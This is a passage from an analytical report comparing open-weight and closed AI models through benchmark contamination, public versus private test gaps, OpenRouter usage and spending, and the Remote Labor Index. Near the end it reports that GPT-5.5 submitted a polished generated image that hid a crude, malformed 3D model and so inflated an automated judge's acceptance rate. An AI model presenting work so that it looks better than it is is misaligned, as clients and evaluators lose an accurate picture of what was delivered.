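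SWE-bench Verified and PortBench are the fairest pair to compare, because both test software engineering, and CAISI ran them with the same basic agent. With the July results included, the comparison covers seven models.

| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 |
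| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 73% | 41% | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 |

Both open-weight models scored much lower on the private test than on the public one, but so did GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from a company with a huge number of subscribers. Opus 4.8 fell by 26 points, and the margins of error are too wide to tell whether that differs from the fall of either open-weight model. The clearest contrast is between two closed developers. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test but lost to it by 17 on the private one, a 23-point swing that is more than four times its standard error.

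Much of this pattern probably arose because SWE-bench Verified had stopped separating very strong models from moderately strong ones. The results do not support a simple rule that closed models keep their scores on unseen questions and open-weight models lose them. They also do not show that Anthropic tunes for SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI doesn't, because GPT-5.5 may just be unusually good at translating programs between languages, and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, fell by less than 10 points.

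### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Each task gives a model a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project and asks for a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the hidden tests were faulty, and models had seen some of the answers.

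OpenAI checked the tests for 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes that didn't use a particular implementation. One test, for example, required a function name that did not appear in the task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task did not specify.

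That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so the leading models were close to that limit and had little room to pull ahead of weaker ones. CAISI later measured 87.1% for Opus 4.8 and 89.6% for Mythos Preview, which suggests that those models passed some of the flawed tasks, possibly by guessing the missing requirements or remembering them.

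OpenAI had already found signs of memorization in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a reference to the software's later release notes, which had introduced that parameter.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 could see the official solution and had 15 turns to get the model to give it, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of tasks or solutions. Opus output a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini described one fix almost exactly.

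All three of these models are closed, so contamination isn't limited to open-weight models. The contamination isn't evidence of cheating, because the tasks come from popular open-source projects that developers use for training anyway. OpenAI didn't run this test on open-weight models, so the experiment can't show whether they have memorized more than closed models.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI might also have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of competitors, especially open-weight ones. But OpenAI's evidence included a failure of its own model, and the flaws in the tests are real whatever its motive.

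OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less memorization. But the best score on that benchmark's 731 public tasks also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated review with human supervision judged 200 tasks to be broken and software engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A model that scores 80% on a test with 30% of its tasks broken must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes were easy because the broken tasks include some whose tests accept an incomplete fix.

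### The case for audit trails

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would show how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, any requirements that the tests assume but the tasks leave out, and what the benchmark's owner did to prevent leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would give a second score for that part.

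Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its overall findings from both audits but not its labels for each task. With those labels, anyone could rescore past results without the flawed tasks and see whether open-weight models lost more than closed ones. He also cites a study in which models did much better on coding questions resembling their training data than on unfamiliar ones. The gap was between 32% and 62.5%, though familiar questions may also be easier.

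He wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on a private test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not give competitors' scores or explain how it had checked the tasks. A private test avoids public contamination, but its owner can tune its models for the test without anyone else knowing.

An audit trail can conflict with secrecy, because a full list of a private test's hidden requirements would help developers prepare for it. An independent auditor could inspect the tasks and publish only a summary, but readers would have to trust the auditor. Public benchmarks don't have this problem, and the labels already exist.

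### An exam with new questions every year

Another way to find unseen questions is to use the latest edition of a yearly test, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. A model that finished training before February 2025 cannot have learned the 2025 questions from the published exam. One comparison used Artificial Analysis's scores to see how much lower 19 models scored on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam.

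| Source of scores | Average fall, Chinese models | Average fall, Western models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 21% | 10% |
| GAIR, a research group | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Vals, a testing company | 11.2% | 10.8% |

The falls are relative, so a model that went from 50% to 40% fell by 20%. People did about 4% better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, so it wasn't harder for them. In the Artificial Analysis scores, the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.09, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. The difference was smaller in the GAIR scores and there was almost none in the Vals scores, though both covered weaker sets of models.

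Individual results also varied widely around the averages. Alibaba's Qwen3 fell by only 2.4%, less than most of the Western models, while two entries for Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell by 18% and 29%. The seven Chinese entries came from only four developers, so they are not seven independent pieces of evidence. Among the Western models, GPT-4o fell by 60%, but only from 15 points to 6. Without it, the average fall for Western models would have been about 6%.

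The comparison did not exclude models that finished training after the 2025 exam. Such a model could have seen both exams, and its score would then drop very little, so a group with more recent training data would look better at new questions even if it was not. Some of the 2025 questions also closely resembled older ones that were already online. The AIME scores weakly suggest that some Chinese developers' models generalized less well to new questions in 2025. They do not show that Chinese models as a group did, or why some might have.

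### What two unseen halves look like

In *GIM*, Meta researchers Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the evidence for tuning. They wrote or commissioned 820 problems that each require several kinds of reasoning at once, and kept 205 of them permanently private. Across 47 combinations of model and settings, public and private scores had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did systematically better on the public set.

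But all 820 problems, including the "public" ones, were still secret when the researchers tested the models, so no developer could have tuned for them. The correlation shows that the public and private sets are well matched, but not whether models score lower on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

A correlation would be a poor test of whether models gained on public questions. It would not change if every model gained the same amount, and it would hardly change if only a few gained, because the models differ so much in ability.

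The result is more useful as a baseline for judging future models. Patel and colleagues measure ability in logits, the logarithm of the odds of success. A model's two scores typically differed by 0.13 logits, or about 3 percentage points on a question of medium difficulty. Only one combination in twenty differed by more than 0.45 logits, or about 11 points. Now that 615 of the problems are public, if a future model does much better on them than on the private ones, the gap would be hard to explain by chance.

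Changing a model's settings can easily shift its score by more than that. Switching from low to high reasoning effort added 0.6 to 0.9 logits for several models, and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored about one logit lower with its reasoning switched off. A tester who used a lower setting for the private test than the developer used for the public one could therefore mistake the resulting drop for a sign of tuning.

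Keeping questions private also does not necessarily keep a benchmark difficult. Patel and colleagues cite a study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues, which found that nearly half no longer separated the best models and that keeping questions private had not prevented this. That could be because models became better at the underlying skill, or because developers practiced on similar questions.

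### Other reasons for a larger fall

Open-weight models can lose points because of the way testers run them. Testers with private questions may not want to send them to a Chinese developer's servers, so they may use another company that hosts the same weights and promises not to keep the data. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, does this, as does Epoch for FrontierMath. If the host makes a small mistake setting up the model, the model will score lower on the private tests but not on the public ones the developer ran itself.

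CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and running them on computers it controlled. It also reproduced some of the developers' scores to check for errors. Bad hosting therefore probably doesn't explain the low PortBench scores. But the scores CAISI reproduced came from science and mathematics questions with short answers, so the check could have missed a fault that appears only when a model uses tools over many steps.

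Small details of the setup can change a model's score. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai to test GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who didn't know about the prompt would have recorded a lower score for reasons unrelated to contamination. CAISI also gave every model the same token limit in its agent tests, which is fair in one sense but could penalize models that need more text.

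With closed models, it is harder to know which model is being tested, because the tester sees only what the service returns and the developer can route different requests to different models without saying so. This could raise scores on hard questions or lower them on questions that look easy. For its capability tests, CAISI had access to versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without their usual system-level safeguards. That is sensible when measuring what a model can do, but the public can't use those versions, so the gap for an ordinary customer may be smaller on tasks that the safeguards block.

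Closed developers have also had more exposure to some private tests. OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath, and anyone who runs ARC-AGI on a closed model has to send the puzzles to its developer, whereas a tester can run open weights on their own computer without sending the puzzles to anyone. If closed developers benefited from this exposure, their models crossed the private thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the gap of 8–10 months is an overestimate.

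Most of the testers have a stake in the results. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and its parent agency, NIST, says President Trump assigned it to work with leading American AI developers. When CAISI announced its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, it said the company's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. But CAISI publishes its settings, and its findings on GLM-5.2's hacking ability agree with those of UK AISI, which has less reason to favor American companies. Meta built GIM and ranks its own models on it. The analysis of 17 benchmarks comes from a group that runs one of the private tests.

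### Openness, country and computing power

Even a fair test of open-weight against closed models would not show what releasing weights does, because the two groups differ in many other ways, most obviously by country. The best open-weight models have nearly all been Chinese, and the best closed ones American. Restricting the open-weight group in the 17-benchmark analysis to Chinese models hardly changed the results since July 2024. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance.

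A few models in Epoch's data break this pattern. The table gives their scores on Epoch's index and, where available, Epoch's estimates of the computing power used to train them, in trillion trillions of operations.

| Model | Country | Weights | Released | Index | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | China | Open | July 2025 | 145.8 | 4.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | US | Open | August 2025 | 140.8 | 4.9 |
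| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | US | Closed | August 2025 | 150.0 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | China | Open | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | China | Closed | March 2026 | 149.1 | Not given |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | US | Closed | April 2026 | 155.1 | Not given |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | China | Open | April 2026 | 151.6 | Not given |

Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is closed, but it scored about the same as Moonshot's open-weight models and well below American closed models from the same period. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 9 points below GPT-5, which came out the same month, but gpt-oss was a much smaller project.

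Computing power may explain much of this. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about 11 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5. A developer with less computing power has to choose its training tasks more carefully, and it may concentrate on the skills that well-known tests measure. Its models would then do relatively badly on unfamiliar work, even if it cared no more about rankings than a competitor with more computing power did. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

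Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee claims that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models through distillation. The committee is making a political case, but if it is even partly right, distillation could also explain larger falls in scores on unseen questions. A model trained on a stronger model's answers could do well on familiar types of question without learning the more general skill behind them.

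The companies also differ in age and income. DeepSeek and Moonshot both date from 2023, so they have had less time than OpenAI to collect customer feedback. But Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, started in 2019 and is older than Anthropic. According to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, though its revenue had doubled every year since 2022. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion by mid-July, around 600 times its 2025 revenue. That valuation gives the company a strong reason to look competitive, but it also had a fast-growing business to protect.

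Testing the effect of income source would require comparing developers that have similar computing power, are in the same country and have the same policy on releasing weights, but earn their money in different ways. Their models would also need to take public and private tests of the same skill. None of these comparisons comes close to meeting those conditions. In CAISI's software tests, the largest difference between two leading closed models was between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, whose developers both earn their money mainly from subscriptions and usage fees.

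## What usage and spending data show

Benchmarks test models on preselected questions, while usage and spending records show which models people choose for their own work and how much they pay for them. These records cover only part of the market, and they measure text processed or money spent rather than how much the models help users.

### What OpenRouter counts

Most public usage data comes from OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests to hundreds of AI models. Developers connect their software to it once and can then switch models easily. Several hosting companies often compete to handle requests for the same open-weight model.

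According to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), OpenRouter logs the time, model, host and number of tokens for each request. The token count includes the user's input, the model's answer and any reasoning before the answer. The researchers, who worked at OpenRouter and at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in OpenRouter, never saw the text itself.

OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* ranks models by the number of these tokens. It doesn't measure spending, answer quality or how many people use a model. A company that runs a program all night can affect the ranking more than thousands of people asking short questions.

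According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), accounts that behaved like agents sent 79% of tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, but made only 21% of the requests. In October 2026, their average request carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for accounts that behaved like people. A ranking by requests could therefore look very different from a ranking by tokens.

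OpenRouter also handles only a small part of the world's AI traffic. In late November 2025 it processed just over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone had averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a shorter article about the same study. OpenRouter's rankings miss the use of models through developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and consumer apps, as well as models that companies run on their own machines, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

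### The rise of open-weight models

Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about a quarter to more than three-quarters in roughly a year. The first row of the table comes from Aubakirova and colleagues, and the other rows come from OpenRouter's 2026 report.

| Period | Open-weight share of tokens |
|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025, average | 27% |
| Week of December 1, 2025 | 31% |
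| Week of November 9, 2026 | 73% |
| Week of November 23, 2026 | 78% |

Chinese developers account for much of the rise. Their open-weight models had as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), an outside analysis of the ranking data, put Chinese developers' share at 52% by April 2026.

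Use of closed models on OpenRouter grew even as open-weight models overtook them. The platform's weekly traffic rose from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion between the weeks of December 1, 2025 and November 23, 2026. Traffic to closed models rose from about 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion, while traffic to open-weight models rose from about 1.7 trillion to 195 trillion. OpenRouter explains that only a few developers had models that worked well as agents at the start of 2026. Open-weight models became good enough during the year, and agents use so many tokens that small differences in price add up quickly.

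A similar shift occurred at Vercel, a web-hosting company that also passes requests to many models. Open-weight models processed 56% of its tokens in August 2026, their first majority there, and the average price per token fell by 23.2% (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

Less than half of this traffic goes to the models that developers enter for first place on leaderboards. In the 30 days to December 7, 2026, the four most-used models on OpenRouter were all labeled "Flash", a name developers usually give to smaller, cheaper models. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 326 trillion tokens, compared with 18.5 trillion for Moonshot's larger Kimi K3.1 Pro and 16.3 trillion for Z.ai's full-size GLM 5.3.

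DeepSeek's two V4.1 Flash models accounted for about 80 of the 210 trillion tokens that Yicai Global reported for the week ending November 22. Without them, the open-weight share that week would have been roughly 60% instead of 75%, so the rise does not depend on DeepSeek alone. The article also gives totals of 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones, but these appear to cover only the nine most-used models, leaving out the other 80 trillion tokens.

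### Whether high scores bring usage

Raman and colleagues, who also built the game-theory model of competition between developers, compared Arena scores with OpenRouter traffic from January 2025 to September 2026. They matched 213 of the 408 models on OpenRouter to an Arena score, and those 213 accounted for 71.3% of tokens. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader accounted for 70% of all tokens. The researchers counted every unmatched model as outside that range, so nearly all the matched tokens went to models within it.

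But 150 points is a wide range. The leader would win about 70% of votes against a model 150 points behind, and in Arena's example from 2025, the tenth-place model was only 63 points behind the first. The result shows that people rarely use weak models for much of their work, but it provides little evidence about how they choose among strong ones.

Raman and colleagues also found that usage had spread out across developers. They measured this with the "effective number" of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. This number is 4 when four developers have 25% each, but only 1.9 when one has 70% and the other three have 10% each. The effective number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

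That trend may since have reversed. CodeSOTA's shares give an effective number of about 4 in spring 2025 and about 10 in spring 2026, which fits what Raman and colleagues found. But by late November, DeepSeek had at least 38% of the tokens. A share that large limits the effective number to about 7, even if the other developers split the rest evenly.

A small analysis from November 2026 seems to contradict the link between scores and usage. The Stochastic Parrot's *Smartest isn't most used* (2026), published by a site that runs regressions automatically, compared 26 models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index with their token usage on OpenRouter over 30 days and found no relationship. The second-highest scorer, GPT-6 Astra, came 20th in usage, and the most-used model in the sample scored below the median.

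The analysis deserves little weight. Its most-used model, GLM-5.3-Flash, processed 55 trillion tokens between October 3 and November 1. But *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion in a single week of that period, so the sample must have left out the most popular model on the platform. The analysis also gave Kimi K3 the score of its low-reasoning setting, which put K3 last, although K3 had ranked third on the index when it launched.

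The estimate is also too imprecise to show that scores don't matter. Within its margin of error, a model that scores 30 points higher than its rival could have three times as many tokens, or only an eighth as many.

Even if a sound analysis of this kind found no relationship, it wouldn't necessarily contradict Raman and colleagues. The 26 models had all been among the 50 most used on at least one day, so developers had already rejected the weak ones. Similarly, height makes a big difference to who gets into professional basketball but is a poor guide to which professionals score most. A good score probably gets a model considered, and then price and how well it suits the task decide how much people use it.

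Other evidence fits this account. The venture investor Tunguz observes that usage surges after new models attract attention and large-scale testing. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that more firms had started using several models, but that most still concentrated their use on one. The economists interpret this as a sign that firms experiment with several models but don't rely on them all for long.

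If buyers use rankings to choose which models to try, then companies with paying customers also need a respectable rank, as the rival hypothesis predicts. Whether customers stay is a better test of the first hypothesis, which predicts that a model with an inflated score will attract users and then lose them. Aubakirova and colleagues tracked how many of each month's new users were still using a model later. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it five months later. Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with the disputed Arena score, had no group that stayed like this, and every month's new users left at about the same high rate.

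Maverick's record seems to fit the first hypothesis, but Maverick is only one model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash retained users just as poorly, though its rank was not in dispute, and it was still among the most heavily used models. DeepSeek's models also had trouble keeping users, but some users came back after a few months, perhaps because they had tried the alternatives and preferred DeepSeek. Users may leave because a better model has come out, even if the old one was as good as its score indicated.

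### Tokens, prices and revenue

A model's revenue is the number of tokens sold times the price per token. Suppose an expensive model processes 1 trillion tokens at $4 per million, while a cheap one processes 10 trillion at $0.20 per million. The expensive model brings in $4 million and the cheap one $2 million, even though the cheap one processes ten times as many tokens. If the cheap model is open-weight and other companies host half of its traffic, its developer might collect only $1 million.

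In 2025 data from Aubakirova and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 processed about twice as many tokens as DeepSeek's V3-0324 at about five times the price per token, so customers spent nearly ten times as much on it.

CodeSOTA estimated how tokens and money were divided among developers on OpenRouter in the four weeks to mid-April 2026.

| Developer | Share of tokens | Estimated share of spending | Average price per million tokens |
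|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.3% | 7.4% | $1.16 |
| Xiaomi | 13.0% | 9.0% | $1.45 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 12.7% | 4.7% | $0.77 |
| Anthropic | 12.3% | 45.8% | $7.78 |
| OpenAI | 9.8% | 24.3% | $5.23 |
| MiniMax | 9.5% | 1.9% | $0.42 |
| DeepSeek | 6.3% | 0.9% | $0.31 |
| Z.ai | 6.0% | 5.4% | $1.88 |

These estimates are rough because CodeSOTA used catalog prices, and customers often pay less, since providers discount text that a model has recently processed. The Claude models in the 2025 data cost customers only about $2 per million tokens in practice. The table also shows that closed models are not always more expensive than open-weight ones. Google's closed models were cheaper on average than models from Xiaomi or Z.ai, and Google can afford low prices because most of its income comes from advertising.

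OpenRouter's own figures confirm the broad pattern. In late 2026, closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on the platform but only about a quarter of the tokens, so each closed-model token brought in roughly eight to ten times as much money as an open-weight one.

Large companies spend an even smaller share of their money on open-weight models. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending, found that open models had 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. Anthropic's share of companies' API spending rose from 40% to 55%, and OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%. Google's fell from 21% to 9%, which fits Lambert's view that Gemini 3's outstanding scores hardly mattered where people used agents for work.

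Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has a reason to present the company as the winner, and its report's web page opens by congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing. Menlo has also invested in OpenRouter. Its finding that closed models get most of the money is still credible because OpenRouter's records support it, even though open-weight models are far more popular on that platform. Anthropic's exact share is less certain.

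Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune, which is about $1.3 billion a week. Customers spent roughly a fortieth of that on all the models on OpenRouter in the week of November 9. Agents sent about 144 trillion tokens that week at an average of $0.12 per million, which comes to $17 million. Agents accounted for 54% of spending on the platform that month, which implies total spending of about $32 million for the week. What developers do on OpenRouter may therefore be a poor guide to what most paying customers do.

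Open-weight developers publish much less about their income. Moonshot's recurring revenue in mid-June worked out to about $75 million a quarter, less than 0.5% of Anthropic's, and Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025 was $105 million. Users spent roughly $8 million on all the open-weight models on the platform in the week of November 9, and the developers had to share that with hosting companies.

Government support may also affect prices. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi argues that it is probably impossible to tell how much Chinese AI companies depend on state subsidies. A subsidized company can sell below cost for longer, so a low price does not necessarily mean that its model is cheap to run.

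*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, to estimate the costs and benefits of openness. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs, so developers must release weights mainly for later rewards rather than current sales. A company has to stay visible while it waits, and a high rank helps, but so would a large group of satisfied users. The finding therefore doesn't show that open-weight developers put rank before usefulness.

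Lambert writes in his newsletter Interconnects that he expects a few closed developers to dominate the most advanced end of the market, much as a few companies dominate cloud computing. He thinks open models will create more value overall, but many companies will share the revenue and profit. If he is right, revenue will understate what open-weight models are worth to their users.

### Why buyers passed over cheaper models

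In 2025, economists were trying to explain why open-weight models had such a small share of the market. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that these models had about 90% of the performance of closed models at release and cost 87% less to run. Yet closed models accounted for nearly 80% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, according to MIT Sloan. In *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025), Nagle asks how much value organizations lose by overlooking open models. He published the article with the Linux Foundation, which promotes wider use of open-source software by companies.

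Demirer and colleagues reached a similar result with data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service. They found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. In a passage quoted by whoisnnamdi in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, they add that the open models' share of tokens stayed below 30%. They concluded that open and closed models differ in ways that measures of intelligence don't capture.

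One such difference could be reliability. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another 98%. They would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but on a 100-step task the first would finish without a mistake 37% of the time and the second only 13%. A model with 90% of a rival's benchmark performance could therefore be worth far less than 90% as much to a customer who needs long tasks done.

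Usage could have been low in 2025 because benchmarks overstated how useful open-weight models were. It could also have been low because customers had not heard of these models, did not want the trouble of switching or did not trust the suppliers. The rapid rise in usage in 2026 makes distrust a less likely explanation on OpenRouter, because customers' attitudes to Chinese companies probably did not improve that much in a year, while the models did improve at agent work. But much of the traffic in 2026 was new, so the customers who avoided open-weight models in 2025 may still be avoiding them.

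Economists also disagree about how strongly customers respond to price. Demirer and colleagues estimated a short-run price elasticity just above one, meaning that a 10% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10%. A developer that cuts its prices would then rise in the usage rankings but earn almost no extra revenue. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a model priced 10% lower had only about 0.5–0.7% more usage. Their figure compares different models, and the cheaper ones tend to be weaker, which hides part of the effect of price.

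Open models' discount is smaller among the most capable models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index and had a list price 70% lower. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but this saving is smaller than the 90% that the economists found across the market in 2025.

### What token counts get wrong

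Free offers can push a model up the usage rankings. In a spring 2026 copy of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, free versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus and StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash ranked second and third. Each processed more tokens than Claude Opus 4.6, which customers had to pay for. In December, a free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked ninth. A developer can therefore raise its usage rank by giving its model away, just as it can tune a model for a benchmark. Developers offer closed models free too, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.6 Plus.

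Usage can also change much faster than quality. Weekly token use of Tencent's Hy4 flash fell 65% in the week to December 7, a few weeks after the model's launch. A price change or a decision by a few large customers is a more likely cause than an equally sharp drop in the model's usefulness.

A model that needs more text to finish a job gets credit for the extra tokens. This matters especially for agents, because an agent usually sends the model everything that has happened so far each time it takes a step. If each step adds c tokens and the job takes n steps, the model reads

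c × (1 + 2 + … + n) = c × n(n + 1)/2

tokens in all. With 1,000 new tokens per step, a job of 30 steps uses 465,000 tokens, while a job of 60 steps uses 1.83 million. A model that takes twice as many steps to do the same work would thus appear about four times as popular.

Repeated input inflates spending less than it inflates token counts. Input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October, and much of it was text the model had already read. OpenRouter reports that a new input token costs customers nearly eight times as much as a stored one, and an output token 28 times as much. Even so, at the same token prices, customers spend more per finished job on an inefficient model than on an efficient one. Cost per successful job would be a better measure, but OpenRouter can't calculate it without knowing which jobs succeeded.

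Raman and colleagues note that OpenRouter's traffic includes requests for which software picked the model automatically. If that software favors low prices, the ranking will reflect that preference as well as people's opinions of the models.

OpenRouter also doesn't count open-weight models that companies run on their own computers, or closed models that customers buy directly from developers or through cloud companies. Nobody has measured both kinds of usage well enough to calculate the open-weight share of all AI use. Open-weight models accounted for 78% of tokens on OpenRouter in late November, 56% on Vercel in August and 19% among the businesses in Menlo's report, but these groups of customers have very different needs.

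Businesses may also reject a model for reasons unrelated to how well it works. A bank or hospital may have rules against sending customers' data to servers in China. Open weights partly solve this problem, because the company can run the model itself or rent it from an American host. But some companies don't allow Chinese models at all, because they fear hidden flaws, expect their own customers to object or think the law might change. Mozilla mentions that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A company that builds a product on a Chinese model may later have to remove it, so a closed American model can be worth a higher price even if it does the job no better.

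## Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index directly tests whether a model's work is good enough, using freelance projects that professionals had already completed. Usage and spending records don't show this.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the index in October 2025. Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built it from 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project includes a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. To help keep the projects out of AI training data, the researchers published only ten of them.

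An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to deliver finished work. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority considers the agent's work at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit for work that falls just short.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is limited evidence that their judgments were reliable, because the agents failed at least 97% of the projects in 2025. Two judges who each rejected 97% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, so a high score wouldn't mean that a model could replace a freelancer.

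### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects. Those six had cost $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of all 240, so Manus had succeeded mostly on cheap ones. Later models did much better.

| Results published | Model or agent | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
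| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from a table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), that figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test.

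Some of the rise up to July came from a better harness. The spending limit per project went from $30 for the first agents to $50 in July, or $150 for Fable 5. Each agent in July also had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent reviewed its work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The older models kept their scores from the simpler setup, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% exaggerates how much the models themselves improved. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is harder to explain by a better harness, since Anthropic reports both in one table and ran the newer model below its highest reasoning setting.

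A model with a higher automation rate can still cost more per accepted project. That cost is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If both models had used their full budgets in July, an accepted project would have cost about $950 with Fable 5 and $600 with Opus 4.8. Most projects finished under budget, so the real costs were lower, but a customer would also have had to pay someone to pick out the good results.

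The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It calibrated the AI judge on older models, then gave it the work of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The judge put the models in nearly the right order but accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed, which anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed. An automated judge can therefore rank models correctly while greatly overestimating how much of their work a client would accept.

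### Gaps between models on paid work and on rankings

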